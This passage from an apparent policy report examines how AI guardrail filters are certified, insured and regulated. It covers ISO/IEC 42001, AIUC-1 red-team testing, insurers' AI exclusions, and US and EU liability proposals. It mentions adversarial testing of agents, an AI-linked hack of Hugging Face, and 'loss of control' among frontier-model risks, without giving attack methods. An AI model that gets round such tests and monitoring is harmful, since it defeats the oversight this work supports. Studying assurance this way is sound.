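The buyer also needs to know who did the checking. Anyone can start a certification business, so many countries have a national body, such as UKAS in Britain, that officially confirms that a certifier is competent. This confirmation is called *accreditation*.

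| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| What the certificate covers | The way an organisation manages AI | A specific AI agent and its controls |
| Who wrote the standard | Two international standards bodies | AIUC, a start-up |
| Who does the checking | A certification body | An outside auditor, plus tests by AIUC |
| Who accredits the checkers | A national accreditation body | AIUC accredits the auditors |
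| Who issues the certificate | The certification body | AIUC |
| How long it lasts | Usually three years, with yearly checks | 12 months, with tests every three months |
| Does it require a guardrail's error rates? | No | No |

The health insurer should ask for the certificate and the audit report behind it, then check that the product name, version and dates match those of the filter it plans to install. If the vendor has replaced the filter's model since the audit, the certificate is weak evidence about the new model.

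### ISO/IEC 42001

The standard dates from December 2023. A company that follows it sets an AI policy, gives named people responsibility, assesses the risks of its systems and their effects on people, audits itself, and corrects the faults it finds. An auditor then checks whether the company does these things.

The company has to measure how well its system works, but it chooses what to measure. A guardrail vendor could track customer complaints and never count the dangerous replies its filter misses. In principle, the filter could miss half of all dangerous replies and the vendor could still qualify, if it had assessed that risk and followed its own procedures.

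In November 2024, AWS announced an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that covers Bedrock, the service that includes the AWS guardrail. The certificate is evidence that AWS manages Bedrock in an orderly way, but it doesn't show that the guardrail blocks 88% of harmful content.

The scheme's main strength is its independence, because accredited certification bodies may not advise a company on building the management system they will later certify. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* lists accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from American, Dutch and British bodies. The British accreditation is recent, since UKAS was still running a pilot when the UK government published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* in September 2025. Buyers can find accredited certification bodies through UKAS's CertCheck service.

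### AIUC-1

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors. In July 2026 it sent comments to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* lists all 51 requirements in force that month, which cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society.

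Some of the standard's requirements fit the health insurer's chatbot well. A certified company needs safeguards against harmful outputs, including high-risk advice, and against replies outside the agent's purpose. The standard gives healthcare advice as an example of such a reply. Outside experts must test both sets of safeguards at least every three months. They must also test other high-risk outputs on the company's list, which could include advice to change a dose.

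AIUC divides the controls under each requirement into those a company "should" have and those it "may" have. A company "should" have an automated filter on inputs, with thresholds that depend on the type of risk, but it only "may" evaluate the filter's false positives and false negatives and measure the performance of safeguards against harmful outputs. So a company could get a certificate for an agent whose filter has unknown error rates. The requirement on checking suppliers doesn't address this, because it concerns suppliers of AI models and covers their data handling, security and compliance, with no mention of accuracy.

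The standard was written for agents, so it is also an awkward fit for a company that sells only a filter. Zeltser, a security executive, writes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC-1 doesn't define an AI agent, so the vendor decides what counts as one and which one to certify. A vendor could certify its own customer service agent and display the badge beside its filter. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered.

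*What is AIUC-1?* (2026), by Schellman, the first accredited auditor, describes a process that usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC looks for gaps in the company's controls, helps close them, and then attacks the agent with simulated threats. The auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the company meets the standard. Sensiba, an auditor with provisional accreditation, says this evidence includes production code, configuration and logs.

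AIUC updates the standard every quarter. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* reports that the January 2026 revision changed dozens of requirements and added controls for voice agents. Frequent updates help the standard keep up with new attacks, but two companies certified six months apart may have met different requirements. Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, also found no published procedure for a company that fails a quarterly test. The health insurer should therefore ask for the latest quarterly results, including any failures and when they were fixed.

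AIUC recommends a new, targeted assessment when a company changes an agent's model, instructions or guardrails. If the health insurer replaced the filter on a certified agent, it should expect to have the affected controls tested again.

### The ElevenLabs tests and insurance policy

In February 2026 ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices and voice agents, became the first company with an insurance policy linked to AIUC-1. ElevenLabs reports that its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, an average of 417 per category. Even if the agents had passed every test, and the tests were independent, the failure rate in an average category could still be as high as 0.7%.

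ElevenLabs doesn't report how many tests its agents failed, or how often they refused harmless requests. Many of the tests may also have been variations on the same attack. Mindgard cautions that AIUC's "5,000+ scenarios" are not 5,000 different techniques.

More than three million voice agents run on ElevenLabs' platform, and the company invites customers to get their own agents certified. It estimates that its built-in safeguards take an agent up to 75% of the way to certification, and reports that one customer had an agent for property inquiries certified in four weeks. A health insurer that built a telephone agent on this platform would need its own certificate, because ElevenLabs can't know what instructions and data the health insurer added.

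Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that ElevenLabs' policy covers the actions of agents that customers deploy. ElevenLabs' announcement lists an agent giving a customer wrong information as an example of an insurable risk, but it doesn't identify the insurer, the maximum payment or the exclusions. Without these, nobody outside the deal can judge whether the policy would pay if an agent's actions put someone in hospital.

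### A certifier that also arranges insurance

AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells related insurance. Zeltser considers the resulting incentives the most serious question about the scheme, and cites the security researcher Zack Korman, who argues that the arrangement creates conflicts of interest at every step. Zeltser compares AIUC with credit rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. A company seeking an AIUC-1 certificate also chooses its own auditor, so auditors may compete by offering quick, easy audits.

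AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. Mindgard's account suggests that this incentive is weaker than it sounds. It cites media reports that AIUC isn't a licensed insurer and works with one, naming Beazley as a partner. The partner would pay the claims, while AIUC would earn commission, part of which may depend on the number of claims. AIUC could therefore earn less after a bad year without bearing the full cost of the losses.

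Timing may also matter, because AIUC can earn money from a certificate this year, while a lawsuit over a certified agent could take several years to lead to a payment. There is no public evidence that AIUC has certified an agent that should have failed, but the scheme is too new for that to be much reassurance.

AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that it has a commercial interest in outside assurance, and that neither assurance nor certification guarantees safety or relieves the company using the AI of responsibility. It also warned that relying on a few assurance providers can create "correlated false confidence".

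### When earlier certifiers got it wrong

Certification has failed buyers before. TRUSTe sold privacy seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors. In 2006 the economist Benjamin Edelman checked sites with the seal against safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested whether sites sent spam or offered harmful downloads. SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of the certified sites untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the other sites, so a visitor who preferred sites with the seal would have been worse off than one who ignored it.

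Edelman attributed this to *adverse selection*. TRUSTe's seal was easy to get, and the sites with the most to gain from it were those that visitors had reason to doubt. The Better Business Bureau had stricter requirements, and sites with its seal were slightly more trustworthy than average, so the problem was TRUSTe's weak checks, not seals in general. A guardrail certificate that doesn't cover error rates could have the same effect, because a vendor with a poor filter needs a certificate more than a vendor with good test results to publish.

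In 2014 the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped its promised annual checks more than 1,000 times. TRUSTe settled with the FTC for $200,000, but no court seems to have held it liable to people who trusted its privacy seal.

TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, certified the quality system of the French breast implant maker PIP. EU law required such a check before PIP could sell its implants. PIP filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone and hid this from TÜV Rheinland's inspectors, who announced their visits in advance. By the time French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010, several hundred thousand women had PIP implants. PIP went bankrupt, so many of the women sued TÜV Rheinland.

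The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that a certifier in this position had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test the devices or examine business records, but had to act on evidence that something was wrong. It left the conditions for liability to national law, and national courts reached different results. Germany's highest civil court rejected one woman's claim against the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, later that year, though in 2020 it accepted that such certifiers can be liable in principle. In 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal held that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent and owed women compensation over the same fraud.

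A guardrail vendor could similarly deceive an auditor by showing it one model and supplying customers with a cheaper one. Unlike PIP's patients, the health insurer can check for changes in the product by running the same 500 stored replies through the filter every night and comparing the verdicts.

Trustwave checked whether businesses that handled payment cards met the card industry's security standard. After hackers stole card data from the payment company Heartland, two of Heartland's insurers, Lexington and Beazley, paid it $30 million. In 2018 they sued Trustwave to get the money back, alleging that it had approved Heartland's security after attackers had already got in. Two banks had also sued Trustwave over a 2013 breach at the retailer Target, but they soon dropped their claims. In a third suit, the casino operator Affinity Gaming alleged that Trustwave had wrongly reported that a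 breach it investigated had been contained.

No court appears to have held Trustwave liable in any of these cases. Beazley, which Mindgard names as AIUC's partner, therefore already knows how much it can cost to insure a company that has passed a security assessment.

The health insurer shouldn't count on recovering its losses from a certifier. The certifier's contract is with the vendor and probably contains its own liability cap. An injured American might sue under section 324A, the negligence rule for companies that provide protective services, but would have to prove one of its grounds, such as reliance on the certifier's work.

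### Is a guardrail a "safety component" under the EU's AI Act?

EU law may eventually require some vendors to obtain more than a voluntary certificate. Article 3(14) of the AI Act defines a safety component as a part of a product or AI system that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. A filter that blocks dangerous medication advice seems to meet this definition. A simple list of banned words would probably fall outside the Act because it isn't an AI system.

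The Act's strict rules apply to *high-risk* systems, and a safety component isn't automatically high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) describe two ways a system can qualify. The first covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of a product, under certain EU product laws, if those laws require an outside body to assess the product. The second covers the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act.

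A support chatbot that explains claim forms is not such a product, so its filter isn't high-risk by the first route. That could change if the health insurer promoted the chatbot as a tool for recommending doses, because such software is generally a medical device that needs outside approval. On the second route, only the entry for critical infrastructure mentions safety components. The clearest example is probably a guardrail that stops an AI agent from sending dangerous commands to a power network.

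| Where the guardrail works | Likely status | Who does the assessment | Duties start |
|---|---|---|---|
| The health insurer's support chatbot | Not high-risk | Nobody | – |
| AI that helps run a power or water supply | High-risk if it is a safety component | The provider itself | 2 December 2027 |
| AI that prices health insurance | Part of a high-risk system | The provider of the whole system | 2 December 2027 |
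| AI that recommends doses as a medical device | High-risk if it is a safety component | The outside body that approves the device | 2 August 2028 |

The dates come from the Digital Omnibus, the package of amendments that took effect in July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the duties for Annex III systems would otherwise have started on August 2, 2026. Systems already on the market when the duties start are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, so a filter with frequent model updates might soon lose its exemption.

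The Omnibus also narrowed what counts as a safety component. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* explains that features which merely assist users or optimise performance will not automatically be high-risk if their failure poses no danger. That would help a vendor whose filter blocks off-topic replies, but not a vendor whose filter is meant to prevent overdoses. Cooley reports that the amendment also exempts machinery from most of the Act's high-risk rules and leaves it to the EU's machinery law. The European Commission proposed similar treatment for medical devices in December 2025, so the last row of the table could still change.

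In a *conformity assessment*, the provider must show that its system meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, logs, human oversight, accuracy and security. For most Annex III systems, the provider does the assessment itself. For a medical device, the assessment is part of the approval the device already needs. In both cases, the provider then signs a declaration and adds the CE mark.

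The Act requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state its accuracy and the measures used, but it sets no minimum detection rate. That disclosure would improve on both voluntary certificates, though a provider could still choose a flattering measure, as platforms can under the DSA. The guidelines are still a draft, and even the final version won't be binding, because the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means.

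### Why few outsiders certify AI products

The UK government has published a roadmap for firms that provide *AI assurance*, meaning they measure and evaluate whether AI systems are trustworthy. The government considered three ways to improve the quality of their work: professional qualifications for the people who do it, certification of their methods, and accreditation of the firms. It chose to start with qualifications. The roadmap does not cover certification of AI products.

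The government gave several reasons for not certifying methods yet. Technical standards for AI are still developing, so a certificate could suggest that experts agree when they don't. Assurance firms often combine methods differently for each customer, which makes a single certificate hard to design. A fixed certificate could also discourage firms from improving a method. The government was also concerned about cost. Many firms stayed out of Common Criteria, an older certification scheme for security products, because of the expense. Approval under that scheme took an average of six months to a year, and a filter's vendor might replace its model twice in that time.

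Accreditation faces a simpler obstacle, since accredited firms would have few standards to certify against. The government therefore set up a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics and define the skills that assurance work requires. It also promised £11 million for new assurance methods. These measures may eventually produce better auditors, but the health insurer still can't buy a certified filter.

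The AI assurance market is small, but forecasts for it are ambitious. The UK government counted 524 companies active in AI assurance in Britain, with about 12,500 employees, and valued their contribution to the economy at £1.01 billion in 2024. Its projection of £18.8 billion by 2035 would require growth of about 30% a year and assumes that the country removes barriers to AI adoption. Independent firms make up a fairly small part of the total, so the £1 billion is a poor measure of how much outside checking takes place.

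The roadmap cites World Privacy Forum research suggesting that as many as 38% of existing AI governance tools may use measures that could themselves lead to harm.

Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* identifies weak demand as a further problem. Companies pay for independent checks when regulation, possible liability or customers push them to, and these pressures are currently too weak. Partnership on AI also found that assurance firms often can't get access to the systems and documents they need. The UK government reports similar complaints. Companies fear exposing trade secrets, and many don't keep the relevant records in a form they could share.

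A buyer can help with both problems. If the health insurer makes an outside test a condition of purchase, at least one vendor has a reason to pay for the test and to give the tester enough access to finish it.

### What liability insurers now exclude

If neither the vendor nor a certifier will pay, the health insurer may claim on its own business insurance. Until recently, most business insurance didn't mention AI, and standard policies covered AI losses because nothing in them excluded such losses. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) calls this "silent AI".

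In January 2026 Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office drafts standard US policy wording, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. They affect general liability insurance, which covers harms a business causes, such as injury, property damage and defamation. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) gives Verisk's description of each exclusion. The table applies them to the father's illness and to an invented claim that the chatbot defamed a doctor.

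| Exclusion | The father's illness | The defamed doctor |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Excluded | Excluded |
| CG 40 48 | Not affected | Excluded |
| CG 35 08, for product liability policies | Excluded | Not affected |

The CG 40 47 exclusion applies to any injury "arising out of" generative AI, a phrase that many American courts read broadly. The father's illness would probably qualify, because a language model wrote the advice that the filter failed to stop. A vendor might still argue that its filter is a classifier, which sorts text and doesn't generate any. That argument would be even weaker for a filter that uses a language model as a judge.

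A review of state filings found 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force across 49 states by mid-2026 (Rosanes, 2026, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*). By April, Chubb, Travelers, AIG and other large liability insurers had filed to use the standard wording or their own version. These records don't show how many customers have lost cover. A lawyer interviewed by Jergler thinks wider use will probably follow the filings, but many policies still don't mention AI. The health insurer has to read its own policy, especially at renewal.

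Other kinds of insurance may not fill the gap. Cyber policies and professional liability policies for technology companies mostly cover financial losses and usually exclude bodily injury. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that AI exclusions are spreading through professional liability policies as well. The father's claim could therefore fall outside every policy the health insurer holds. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in August that no "admitted" product, meaning one sold with state regulators' approval, replaced the lost cover. Specialist policies exist, but their terms vary and a buyer may need a broker to find one.

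A buyer also needs to check what the vendor's insurance excludes. A start-up with €500,000 in the bank might offer a €10 million policy as proof that it could pay a large claim. If that policy excludes generative AI, it does very little to show that the start-up could pay a claim involving generative AI.

The health insurer must also be careful about what it tells a liability insurer. In 2022 Travelers went to court to cancel a manufacturer's cyber policy because the manufacturer had wrongly stated that it used a certain login protection throughout its systems. The manufacturer agreed to the cancellation. If the health insurer copied a brochure's claim that a filter blocks 99% of dangerous replies into its application, or forgot that the filter was in logging mode, it could lose its cover when it needed it.

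### Do premiums reward a better guardrail?

In theory, liability insurance premiums could encourage companies to buy better filters. In the earlier negligence example, a filter that missed 20 dangerous replies a month instead of 50 prevented about $90,000 of harm a year. A liability insurer that knew both miss rates could charge the health insurer about that much less if it used the better filter. That would give the health insurer a strong financial reason to buy it.

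Fortune (2025) reported at AIUC's launch that the company would price its insurance according to how safe a system is. Neither AIUC nor ElevenLabs seems to have published a premium, so there is no public evidence that a better guardrail has lowered anyone's premium.

Liability insurers would learn about filters very slowly from claims alone. If there is one injury for every 200 misses, a customer would average 1.2 injuries a year with the better filter and three with the worse one. If injuries happen independently, the customer with the better filter would still have two or more in about a third of years, and the customer with the worse filter would have one or none in about a fifth. With one year of claims from each, an insurer could easily mistake the worse filter for the better one. Acceptance tests on 1,000 dangerous replies would distinguish the two much more reliably.

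Liability insurers don't necessarily ask for such results. Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to supply them with evidence about AI risks, argues that insurers are excluding AI faster than they are learning to cover it. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) reports her figure that standard cyber controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents. Kenneally has a product to sell, but if she is even roughly right, an insurer would learn little about a filter from an ordinary cyber insurance questionnaire.

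Another difficulty, according to Lyons, is that an AI error can recur thousands of times before anyone notices. A liability insurer, like a vendor asked for a higher cap, has to allow for many claims at once. It might therefore charge more to cover a popular filter than it would based on the miss rate alone, or limit how many of the filter's users it covers. Partnership on AI concludes that insurance is "not a ready-made lever" for increasing the use of outside checks, because insurers need many of the tests and standards that assurance firms still lack.

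The reinsurer Munich Re has backed AI vendors' performance guarantees since 2018, including one on an error rate. In 2021, with Munich Re's backing, Deep Instinct, which sells malware detection software, announced a guarantee of a low false positive rate and a warranty of up to $3 million against ransomware. A guardrail vendor could offer the same kind of guarantee for the 98% detection rate in the health insurer's contract. A reinsurer would want to see how the vendor had measured that rate before backing it, so the health insurer could learn how much the vendor trusts its own figure just by asking for a guarantee.

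## Which rules should govern safety claims

A guarantee backed by a reinsurer would settle many of the health insurer's doubts about a filter, but no law obliges a vendor to offer such a guarantee. Lawmakers could leave safety claims to contracts, police the advertising, make vendors pay for injuries, or bring in outside certifiers. Most people who argue for one of these options are writing about AI or business in general, so their arguments don't always fit guardrails.

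### How poor filters can drive out good ones

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof explained how good products can disappear from a market. Sellers of used cars know which ones are bad, but buyers don't, so buyers offer a price based on average quality. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price. Average quality then falls, and buyers offer even less.

Suppose a good filter costs its vendor €100,000 a year to provide and is worth €150,000 to a buyer, while a poor one costs €20,000 and is worth €40,000. If half the filters on sale are good and buyers can't tell which, a buyer will pay at most the average value, €95,000. That is less than a good filter costs to provide, so vendors stop selling good ones. Buyers then know that only poor filters remain and pay no more than €40,000. With these figures, good filters stay on the market only if they make up at least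 55% of it.

The insurer can find out which filters are good by running an acceptance test for about $20,000. A company that pays €3,000 a year for a filter won't spend that much on testing it. If a vendor's 100 customers each ran such a test, they would spend $2 million in total on largely overlapping work, and a licence that bans publication would stop them from sharing the results.

Akerlof noted that guarantees, brand names and licensing can counteract the problem. A guaranteed detection rate is especially informative because a vendor with a poor filter would pay more to honour it than one with a good filter.

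### When liability works better than regulation

Liability makes a company pay after an injury, while regulation sets requirements in advance. The legal economist Steven Shavell described the conditions that favor each in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). For guardrail vendors, some of these conditions favor liability and others favor regulation.

Liability works better than regulation when companies understand a risk better than a regulator does, because they can find the cheapest way to reduce it. This favours liability here, since the vendor knows its model and the latest attacks, the insurer knows its members' questions and its own settings, and a regulator starts with none of this knowledge. But if only the vendor had to pay, the insurer would have less reason to make sure that the filter receives the whole conversation.

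Liability deters a company less when it can't pay for the harm it might cause. In the earlier example, one bad update could bring claims for €300 million. A vendor with €6 million in assets could pay only 2% of that, and the other 98% would give it no further financial reason to test updates carefully. A large cloud provider could pay in full. Inability to pay is therefore a reason to impose safety requirements on small vendors. Compulsory liability insurance is an alternative, though insurers' new AI exclusions would make it harder to buy.

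Liability also works poorly when injured people don't sue, which favours regulation. The father, for example, may not connect his illness with the chatbot. Suppose a vendor could prevent €90,000 of injuries a year by cutting its miss rate from 5% to 2%. If only one injured person in ten sued and won, the vendor would save €9,000 a year in compensation. An improvement costing €20,000 a year would therefore lose the vendor money, even though it would be well worth making.

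Shavell also considered administrative costs. Courts have little to do when nobody is hurt, but a regulator has to check every filter, even one on a shop's chatbot that only gives opening hours. He concluded that combining liability and regulation is often best.

### The case for each answer

*Contract Theory and the Limits of Contract Law* (Alan Schwartz and Robert Scott, 2003) argues that courts should enforce agreements between firms as written, with few mandatory rules, because firms know their own business better than judges do. The paper is about firms in general, not AI, but on its view the insurer can choose between a cheap filter with a low liability cap and a more expensive one with a high cap. A ban on low caps would make the shop with the opening-hours chatbot pay for cover it doesn't need. The argument is convincing for losses that fall only on two well-informed companies. It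 doesn't help the father, who had no part in the contract, and many buyers lack expertise, according to Pentera's survey.

The FTC's refusal to require outside testing in the Workado case suggests that it comes closest to the view that deception law is enough. Beales, Muris and Pitofsky defend the agency's flexible evidence rule for advertising in general. This approach suits a technology that changes every few months because nobody has to define a good filter in law. The agency only asks whether a vendor's evidence supports its claims. But a vendor can avoid scrutiny by advertising no figures, and the FTC brings few cases.

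Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley propose strict liability for AI systems in general. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, their bill encourages safe AI without prescribing the steps a company must take. For guardrails, the argument is that a vendor that must pay for injuries will look for failures that official tests don't cover. Nobody prominent seems to have proposed a special rule for vendors of protective products, although the EU's directive requires courts to consider whether such a product failed to serve its purpose.

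Strict liability could also discourage vendors from selling useful filters. In the earlier example, a filter with a 5% miss rate cut injuries from 60 a year to three. If the vendor had to pay for all three and left the market as a result, 57 more people a year would be hurt. This objection is weaker if the vendor pays only when its filter is defective, or if it can raise its price.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants mandatory checks before the most advanced AI models are released. *SB 813* (2026), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes his June 2026 essay, which compares these models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs. He proposes that a qualified outsider test models above a certain level of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. Under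 his proposal, the authorities could block a model that failed.

Applying the same rule to guardrails would protect people who never sue, and it would work even if the vendor had no money. It would need a standard for error rates, which neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor AIUC-1 provides. A regulator could approve a filter for a stated use, such as medication advice in English, much as it approves a drug for a particular disease. But if approval took six months and the vendor replaced its model every three months, buyers would always be using an outdated version or an unapproved one.

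In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, proposes rewarding certification instead of requiring it. The government would authorise private certifiers, and developers of advanced models who opted in would receive protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of models. The closest example involving a bought safety component comes from the age-check industry, which has asked for a similar defence for companies that use its certified products.

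Legal protection would give vendors a reason to pay for tests that too few customers now demand. Private certifiers could also update their tests faster than a legislature can amend a law. Shavell objects that a company protected from liability by compliance has no reason to do more than the standard requires, even where its own product is unusually risky. Vendors might also choose the most lenient certifier, and the father could lose his claim because a vendor had passed a test that contained no medical questions.

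### Four failures under five sets of rules

The table applies each answer to four failures. In the last column, the filter did catch 99% of the test items, but those items were much easier than the insurer's replies.

| Rules | False 99%, nobody hurt yet | Insurer's lost customers | Father's injury | True 99% on an easy test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Covered if the figure is in the contract | Covered if the contract lists this loss, up to the cap | He has no claim under it | Covered only if the contract specifies a suitable test |
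| Deception law | A regulator can stop the claim | Usually no compensation, though some US states let businesses sue | Usually no compensation | Covered if the advertisement implies a broader test |
| Strict liability | Not covered | Usually not covered | Covered if a defect caused it | Not covered until someone is injured |
| Required certification | Caught if the certifier measures error rates | No compensation | May be prevented, but no compensation | Caught only if the official test is realistic |
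| Voluntary certification with legal protection | Caught only if the vendor applies and the certifier measures error rates | No compensation | Harder to claim for | May protect the vendor |

No single set of rules covers every column. Deception law and certification can apply before anyone is hurt, but neither usually compensates the people harmed.

Claims based on easy tests cause the most trouble. A vendor that truthfully reports "99% on a public collection of hateful texts" has named its test, so a deception case would probably fail. But a small company without an expert might buy the filter without realizing that the figure doesn't measure how well it handles medication advice.

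### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in the U.S. Senate in September 2025. Its definition of an AI system includes software that uses statistical or other computational methods to make or assist decisions, so the Act would almost certainly cover a safety filter. An injured person could sue the developer over careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express warranty or an unreasonably dangerous defect. The developer would be liable for such a defect even if it had taken every possible care and had no contract with the injured person.

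The warranty provision could make it expensive for a vendor to advertise a detection rate that its filter doesn't meet. The bill treats any material, positive statement about a product as a warranty, even if the injured person never saw it. Suppose a vendor advertises a 99% detection rate, but its filter misses 5% of dangerous replies. Suppose also that a filter with the advertised rate would miss one in five of the replies that the vendor's filter misses. The father could then argue that the promised filter would have had an 80% chance of catching the reply that hurt him. For a filter that met a court's standard of a 2% miss rate, the chance would be only 60%.

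The insurer probably couldn't bring a claim under the bill for its lost customers, because only the US attorney general, state attorneys general, individuals and groups of individuals may sue. This is true although the bill's definition of harm includes financial injury and one heading refers to harm to a business. The bill would also make contract terms between a developer and its customer unenforceable if they "unreasonably" limit liability for harm, but a court would have to decide whether a cap of 12 months' fees is unreasonable.

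Under the bill, a court would have to dismiss the case against a company that only uses an AI system if the developer is also in the case and can pay, and if the company neither substantially modified the system nor intentionally misused it. If the developer is insolvent, the user company may have to pay in its place. The insurer would therefore have a strong reason to check a start-up's finances. The insurer might also count as a developer, because it assembled the chatbot and the bill's definition includes anyone who designs or owns an AI system.

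Bexis (2025), writing on a product liability blog, objects that the bill's findings cite deaths linked to chatbots although no court had yet found a company liable. Supporters could answer that legislators needn't wait for a verdict before writing a safety law, particularly when companies settle.

The bill has not moved since the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee, according to Modern Action's *Contact Congress about S. 2937*. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, but its ideas may return. A longer draft from Senator Blackburn's office includes a title on AI products with headings very similar to the bill's.

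Other federal proposals focus on AI developers or agents. The CLAIM Act, a proposal from Representative Lori Trahan, would lower the barriers to lawsuits against AI developers by third parties (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy would make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Senate negotiators have drafted a duty of care for AI companies that would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). In late November, Senate Democrats were still debating how to regulate AI quickly in the next Congress (Associated Press, 2026, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*).

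### California's SB 813 and other audit laws

California has chosen voluntary certification, but with almost none of the legal protection that Ball recommends. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026. The final text, reproduced on GovBuddy's *SB 813*, requires a state agency to write criteria by January 2028 for designating *independent verification organizations*, outside auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. No company has to hire one. Fathom (2026), which sponsored the bill, presented it as a way to encourage independent verification of AI safety.

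An earlier version apparently went further, since LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes a legal presumption that could have protected developers of certified models in lawsuits. Under the final law, an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm. A vendor could show a jury its audit, and the father's lawyer could point out that the auditor never examined medication advice. The final rule answers much of Shavell's objection but makes certification less valuable to vendors, so fewer may pay for it.

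SB 813 may not produce error rates for filters. It defines an audit as a check of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. That seems closer to ISO/IEC 42001 than to an acceptance test. Designated auditors must describe their metrics in their applications and summarise their methods in annual reports. A buyer could use those summaries to see whether an auditor counts misses and false positives.

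Auditors may accept payment from the companies they assess, but the payment can't depend on the result. This rule prevents the crudest conflict of interest, though an auditor may still want repeat business. Independent investigations can also be expensive. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026), the evaluator METR used $400,000 worth of AI processing to investigate a hack of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI, whose own systems were involved in the hack, paid for the processing. A filter with one narrow job should cost far less to check.

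The trade group TechNet opposed SB 813 because different state rules could force companies to meet conflicting standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected to an earlier plan for a seven-member commission, arguing that seven people couldn't know enough about every industry that uses AI. The final law has no commission, but the objection still applies to filters, because an agency that understands medication advice may know little about power grids.

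A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors and prohibits unregistered companies from offering AI audits, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Laboratories that test guardrails in California will need to find out whether their work counts as an audit. Virginia has told a state commission to study licensing for AI auditors.

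Illinois made annual outside audits mandatory, but only for major developers of advanced AI models, as Fox-Sowell (2026) reports in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a federal discussion draft, would require large developers to hire licensed auditors twice a year. Neither measure would cover a company that sells only a filter.

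### The EU's withdrawn directive and Florida's request

The EU planned to pair its new product liability law with an AI Liability Directive. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and formally withdrew it in the second half of 2025, according to Chambers, which links the withdrawal to wider concern about excessive regulation. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, but once they showed that a company had breached a duty of care, a court could in some cases have presumed that the breach caused the AI's harmful output. For systems that aren't high-risk, such as the insurer's chatbot, the presumption would have applied only if the court considered the causal link excessively difficult to prove.

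The withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive matters most for losses that the product liability directive excludes. The member who paid for an operation after wrong advice about her coverage might have used the withdrawn directive, if her country's law compensated that kind of loss. She now has to rely on ordinary national law.

On September 28, 2026, Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier asked a court in Highlands County for an order against OpenAI, according to News Service of Florida's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026). The order would temporarily stop the company from developing AI models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports his argument that OpenAI can't properly regulate its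 own technology. No decision on the request appears to be public.

"Guardrails" in this request may mean outside supervision in general, not filter software. If the court ordered OpenAI to use an outside filter, it would have to decide how well the filter must work. Otherwise, OpenAI could comply by installing one that misses half of all harmful replies. The court would also need to define "third-party", because AI developers buy some of the companies that test AI, as OpenAI did with Promptfoo.

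### Publishing error rates on a common test

A narrower law could let vendors sell any filter but require them to publish its error rates on a common test. A vendor could no longer publish only its results on an easy test, and small buyers could compare products without testing each one themselves.

In theory, vendors should publish their results without a law. The vendor with the best results gains by publishing them, the next best then has to publish to avoid looking like the worst, and so on. Economists call this *unravelling*. It depends on a common measure and on buyers who treat silence as a bad sign. The guardrail market has too little of either, and even F5 and Microsoft leave out important error rates.

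*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) supports the general approach for the most advanced AI models. It recommends both clear standards for what companies must publish and independent checks of safety claims.
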